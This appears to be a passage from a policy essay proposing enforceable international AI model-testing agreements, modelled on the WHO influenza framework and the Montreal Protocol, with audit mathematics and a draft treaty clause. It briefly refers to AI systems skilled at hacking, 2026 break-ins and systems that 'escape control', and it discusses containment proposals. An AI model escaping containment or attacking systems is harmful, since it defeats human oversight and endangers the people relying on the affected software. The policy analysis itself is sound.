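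Companies that use the network also make yearly payments, which together should equal half of its running costs. WHO estimated those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' share came to about $28 million a year, nearly three times CAISI's expected funding for 2026. WHO initially set aside 70% of the payments for preparing countries for a pandemic and 30% for responding to one.

Unlike the AI laws, the framework obliges both sides to share across borders. But the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines. Arbitration could easily take longer than the emergency, and a government might ban exports, as India did with Covid vaccines in 2021. Companies can also sometimes make a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence, and the contract is much weaker if they don't need a sample.

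A similar AI contract could offer companies test questions, native speakers to grade the answers, and a result that many governments would accept. In return, companies would provide money and early access to their models. If joint testing cost $20 million a year and companies paid half, as in the influenza framework, they would together owe $10 million a year. If a company broke the contract, an arbitrator could order it to pay compensation. Arbitration would not help if the company's own government had forbidden it to share the model.

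The Network already gives away its test methods, which helps inclusion but leaves it with less to bargain with. Test results that many countries recognise may be the best thing it can offer, because a company would rather pass one set of tests than thirty. Britain and Canada made a start on this in October 2026, when they promised to work on compatible standards that would help countries recognise one another's security practices. But their agreement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, commits them only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

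### What countries without frontier companies could withhold

Indonesia had something vaccine makers could not easily replace. Most countries without frontier AI companies have less to bargain with, though some could achieve a lot by acting together.

Countries' strongest leverage is probably access to their markets. A government can refuse to buy a model for its hospitals and tax offices, or ban its sale, unless the developer allows testing. The EU can do this alone, and India might be able to. Rwanda can't, because a developer could leave without losing much money, and Rwandans would lose a useful tool. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than cost. Hospitals and power companies also tend to be large customers, so a purchasing rule shared by several countries could influence developers without restricting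 what ordinary people use.

Language expertise is harder to withhold because companies can hire native speakers directly. An institute has more to offer if it combines trained graders, knowledge of local fraud and official recognition of the results.

Governments could also refuse access to data. Companies have already collected much of the public internet, so closing a national archive now might have little effect on them. Health records are more valuable because hospitals and governments still control them. But these records are a poor thing to trade for access to a model, because patients didn't agree to the deal and would bear the risk of a leak.

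In theory, the countries that supply chip-making equipment have the most power to enforce a commitment to inclusive research. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea make other essential parts and materials. But Japan and South Korea were among nine countries that signed an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains in November 2026, and the Netherlands was expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Threatening to withhold machines would go against the declaration's aim, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off AI models, chips or military help.

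A coalition would be stronger than any of its members alone, but it could not match the leaders in computing power. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The forum thinks mid-sized economies could pool enough talent, data and computers to build a competitive model. They would then have their own frontier developer, which would give them something to exchange, but this would take years and large sums. Brookings puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at almost $286 billion.

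### Benefits for members

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how governments can use trade restrictions to encourage countries to join a treaty. Its members had to ban imports of certain ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could still trade in these chemicals if it proved that it was following the treaty's rules.

China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for the alternatives. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority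 in each group. For 2024 to 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report every year on the ozone-depleting substances they produce and trade, and a committee looks into suspected breaches. The committee usually offers help first, and the members can later suspend a country's rights under the treaty. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop production on time, the other members limited its exports. International funders then helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped in 2000.

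An AI agreement could copy the fund fairly easily. Members would pay for testers, secure premises and computing time in countries that can't afford them, and countries that took the money would have to publish their results. Members could also get early warnings about software flaws that a new model had found, as long as they kept sharing. These warnings would matter a great deal to any country whose hospitals run on the affected software.

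If Nigeria loses a warning under that last penalty because its ministry failed to file reports, Nigerian patients may suffer, and criminals may use the flaw to attack other countries too. Members would do better to suspend a country's votes and funding first, and to keep sending it warnings about immediate dangers.

The trade limits are harder to copy. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and the United States, a leading producer, wanted the treaty. According to the Paris Peace Forum's figures, all other countries together have about 25% of AI computing power, so they could not meet the same two-thirds rule without the United States, which could meet it alone. A group without the United States could therefore set conditions for its own market, but it could not cut the leading companies off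 from what they need.

### An international body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking. It would also keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Until governments agree on formal oversight, the scientists want developers to strictly contain their systems, starting immediately. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want new models to start out disconnected from outside networks.

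The proposal would help countries learn from one another's accidents, but it is mainly about containment and barely covers who gets to do research. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He considers the summer's incidents mostly engineering failures. Even if he is right, an incident register could be useful, since engineers in other fields learn from failures. Virkkunen thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with systems that escape control. It may be enough for Europe, but it does not provide Brazil or Indonesia with information or tests.

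Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", with the transparency and access needed to make AI safe. He told the UN this in September, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he wants Britain to be an "honest broker". That will be difficult while Britain depends on American permission for its own testing.

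On 30 November Burnham gave members of parliament more detail. He hopes leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four safeguards: humans stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage risks, and the public benefits. UK AISI was due to publish proposed technical standards before the December summit in Miami. The Reuters report *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (Head Topics, 2026) describes one of the principles as independent verification of AI development.

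The compact's form is still undecided. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'Coalition of the Willing' for AI"), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, quotes an unnamed senior figure who expects something like a coalition of the willing. It also reports that Britain would probably avoid any major move in Miami and start with private talks. Britain needs American and Chinese support, and the G20's ministers have already endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise countries against creating new AI regulators.

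The G20 can't bind its members, but it has created useful institutions before. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board. The board's standards are not legally binding, but its members agree to let others review how well they carry them out, and national regulators turn many of the standards into law. An AI board could work the same way. It would still need a rule on sharing, because the "independent experts" in Burnham's plan could all be British or American. The African Union and the EU have seats at the G20, but most countries in Asia and Latin America have none.

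### What outsiders could verify

Whichever route governments choose, somebody has to check whether institutes and companies really share. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Can others check it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $2 million a year into a fund | Yes | Bank records |
| Host two foreign scientists | Yes | The scientists and their own institute |
| Give a named institute 15 working days with a model before release | Yes | Login records and the launch date |
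| Sell the same model that the institute tested | Partly | A digital fingerprint of the model |
| Share the results of every registered test | Partly | Random audits |
| Share every important finding | No | Nobody else may know that the finding exists |

A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model would almost certainly change the code, so an inspector could compare the code for the model an institute tested with the code for the one on sale. But customers can't do this themselves if the model stays on the company's servers. Even if the codes match, the company could have changed the filters, instructions or tools around the model, which can greatly affect what users can do.

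To check whether institutes share their test results, governments could borrow a practice from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials before starting them so that others will notice if the results never appear. Tests of unreleased AI models usually run on the developer's computers, so the developer has its own record of them. An auditor could compare that record with the results an institute has shared.

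Suppose that the developers' records show 200 tests in a year and an institute has hidden the results of w of them. If auditors pick k tests at random, the chance that they find at least one hidden result is

1 − C(200 − w, k) / C(200, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. With ten hidden results and 30 audits, the chance is about 81%. With only one hidden result it is 15%, and that one could be the most important. Auditors should therefore check every test of a model's most dangerous abilities and use random samples for the rest.

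This method fails if the developer and the institute both want to hide a result, for example because it would embarrass them. It also misses research that an institute does on its own computers and never registers. Protection for whistleblowers would help with both problems, though a government that cares about secrecy may not want its own testers to have it. A treaty can require institutes to share what is on record, but nobody can reliably enforce a duty to share everything they know.

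### Objections and replies

Some findings, such as a new way to make a model help with a biological weapon, should stay secret, and no rule on inclusion should require an institute to circulate them. But institutes can share much of what others need to know, such as the type of test, the model, the result and whether the developer has fixed the problem, without sharing the method. An institute that withholds a finding could give a general reason to an auditor with security clearance and record that it has withheld something, so that its partners know how much it is withholding.

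Governments may also object that foreigners have no right to inspect their companies. President Trump has rejected any international scheme to control AI, and there is no good way to force the United States to accept one. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a milder position at the Paris meeting in November. She supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, Libnanews reported. Contracts and conditions of sale leave more room for such differences than a world regulator would. A country that requires tests before a model enters its own market is also exercising its sovereignty, and the developer can choose not to sell there.

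Testing delays a model's release, which can be harmful if the model would help doctors or programmers. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should consider the downsides of delaying new products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the launch that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The break-ins of 2026 were actual harm, so his standard supports at least some checks. A fixed testing period would limit the delay. If institutes test at the same time and developers can release the model after 15 working days even if testing isn't finished, including more countries doesn't lengthen the delay.

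The risk of leaks to rivals is the hardest objection to answer, because it grows with the number of testers. If each institute independently has a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n for n institutes, or about 10% with ten institutes and 26% with thirty. But they don't all need access to every model. If three institutes, chosen in rotation from a list of thirty, test each model, the chance of a leak is about 3% per model, assuming the same 1% risk for each tester. Rotation lets more countries take part over time while few people see any single model. Developers can also keep the weights on their own servers, so that a careless tester can leak results but not the model.

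A rival government might join just to collect hacking methods. Members could require background checks and have new institutes start with less sensitive tests, as long as the requirements are public and the same for everyone. China and the United States could at least exchange incident reports under the same agreement, which would be better than leaving either out.

### A clause that could be enforced

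The governments at Bletchley resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". A treaty could replace that with something like this:

An agreement could require each member to make frontier developers in its territory give three institutes at least 15 working days to test each new frontier model before release. A secretariat would choose the institutes in turn from a public list of qualified ones, and at least one would come from a member that has no frontier developer. Each institute would register its tests before starting them and share the results with all members within 60 days. It could withhold details that could help someone cause serious harm, but would have to record that it had done so and explain why to independent auditors. Members would pay for testers from countries that cannot afford them, in proportion to each member's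 share of the world's AI computing power. Any state that accepted these duties could join. The auditors would compare the register with developers' records and with the results that members received, and publish their conclusions. A member that broke the rules would first receive any help it needed to comply. If the breach continued for six months, it would lose its vote and its access to other members' unpublished results until it complied, but the other members would still have to warn it of immediate dangers.

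| | Bletchley | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody legally | Member states, and developers through national law |
| What it requires | "Support" | Access, registered tests, shared results and money |
| Who checks | Nobody | Independent auditors |
| What a breach costs | Nothing | Loss of votes and unpublished results |
| Must anyone share across borders? | No | Yes, with recorded exceptions |

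The treaty would also have to define a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, while the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses severe risks. A fixed threshold is easy to check but soon goes out of date, so members should review it every year.

Money would not be the main obstacle. If the fund paid for 20 evaluations a year at $340,000 each, roughly the cost of the Brazilian example, it would need $6.8 million annually. If every country joined the treaty, the United States would pay about $5.1 million, China $1 million and the EU $340,000.

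The United States would almost certainly reject the first paragraph at present. The Network's members could adopt the rest for tests they already run, although several would need permission from the companies whose models they test. The EU could apply a version of the first paragraph by itself if it changed its law to make testing by listed institutes a condition of sale in Europe. An American company would then have to get Washington's permission for the tests or give up the European market, so it would have a reason to lobby for that permission.
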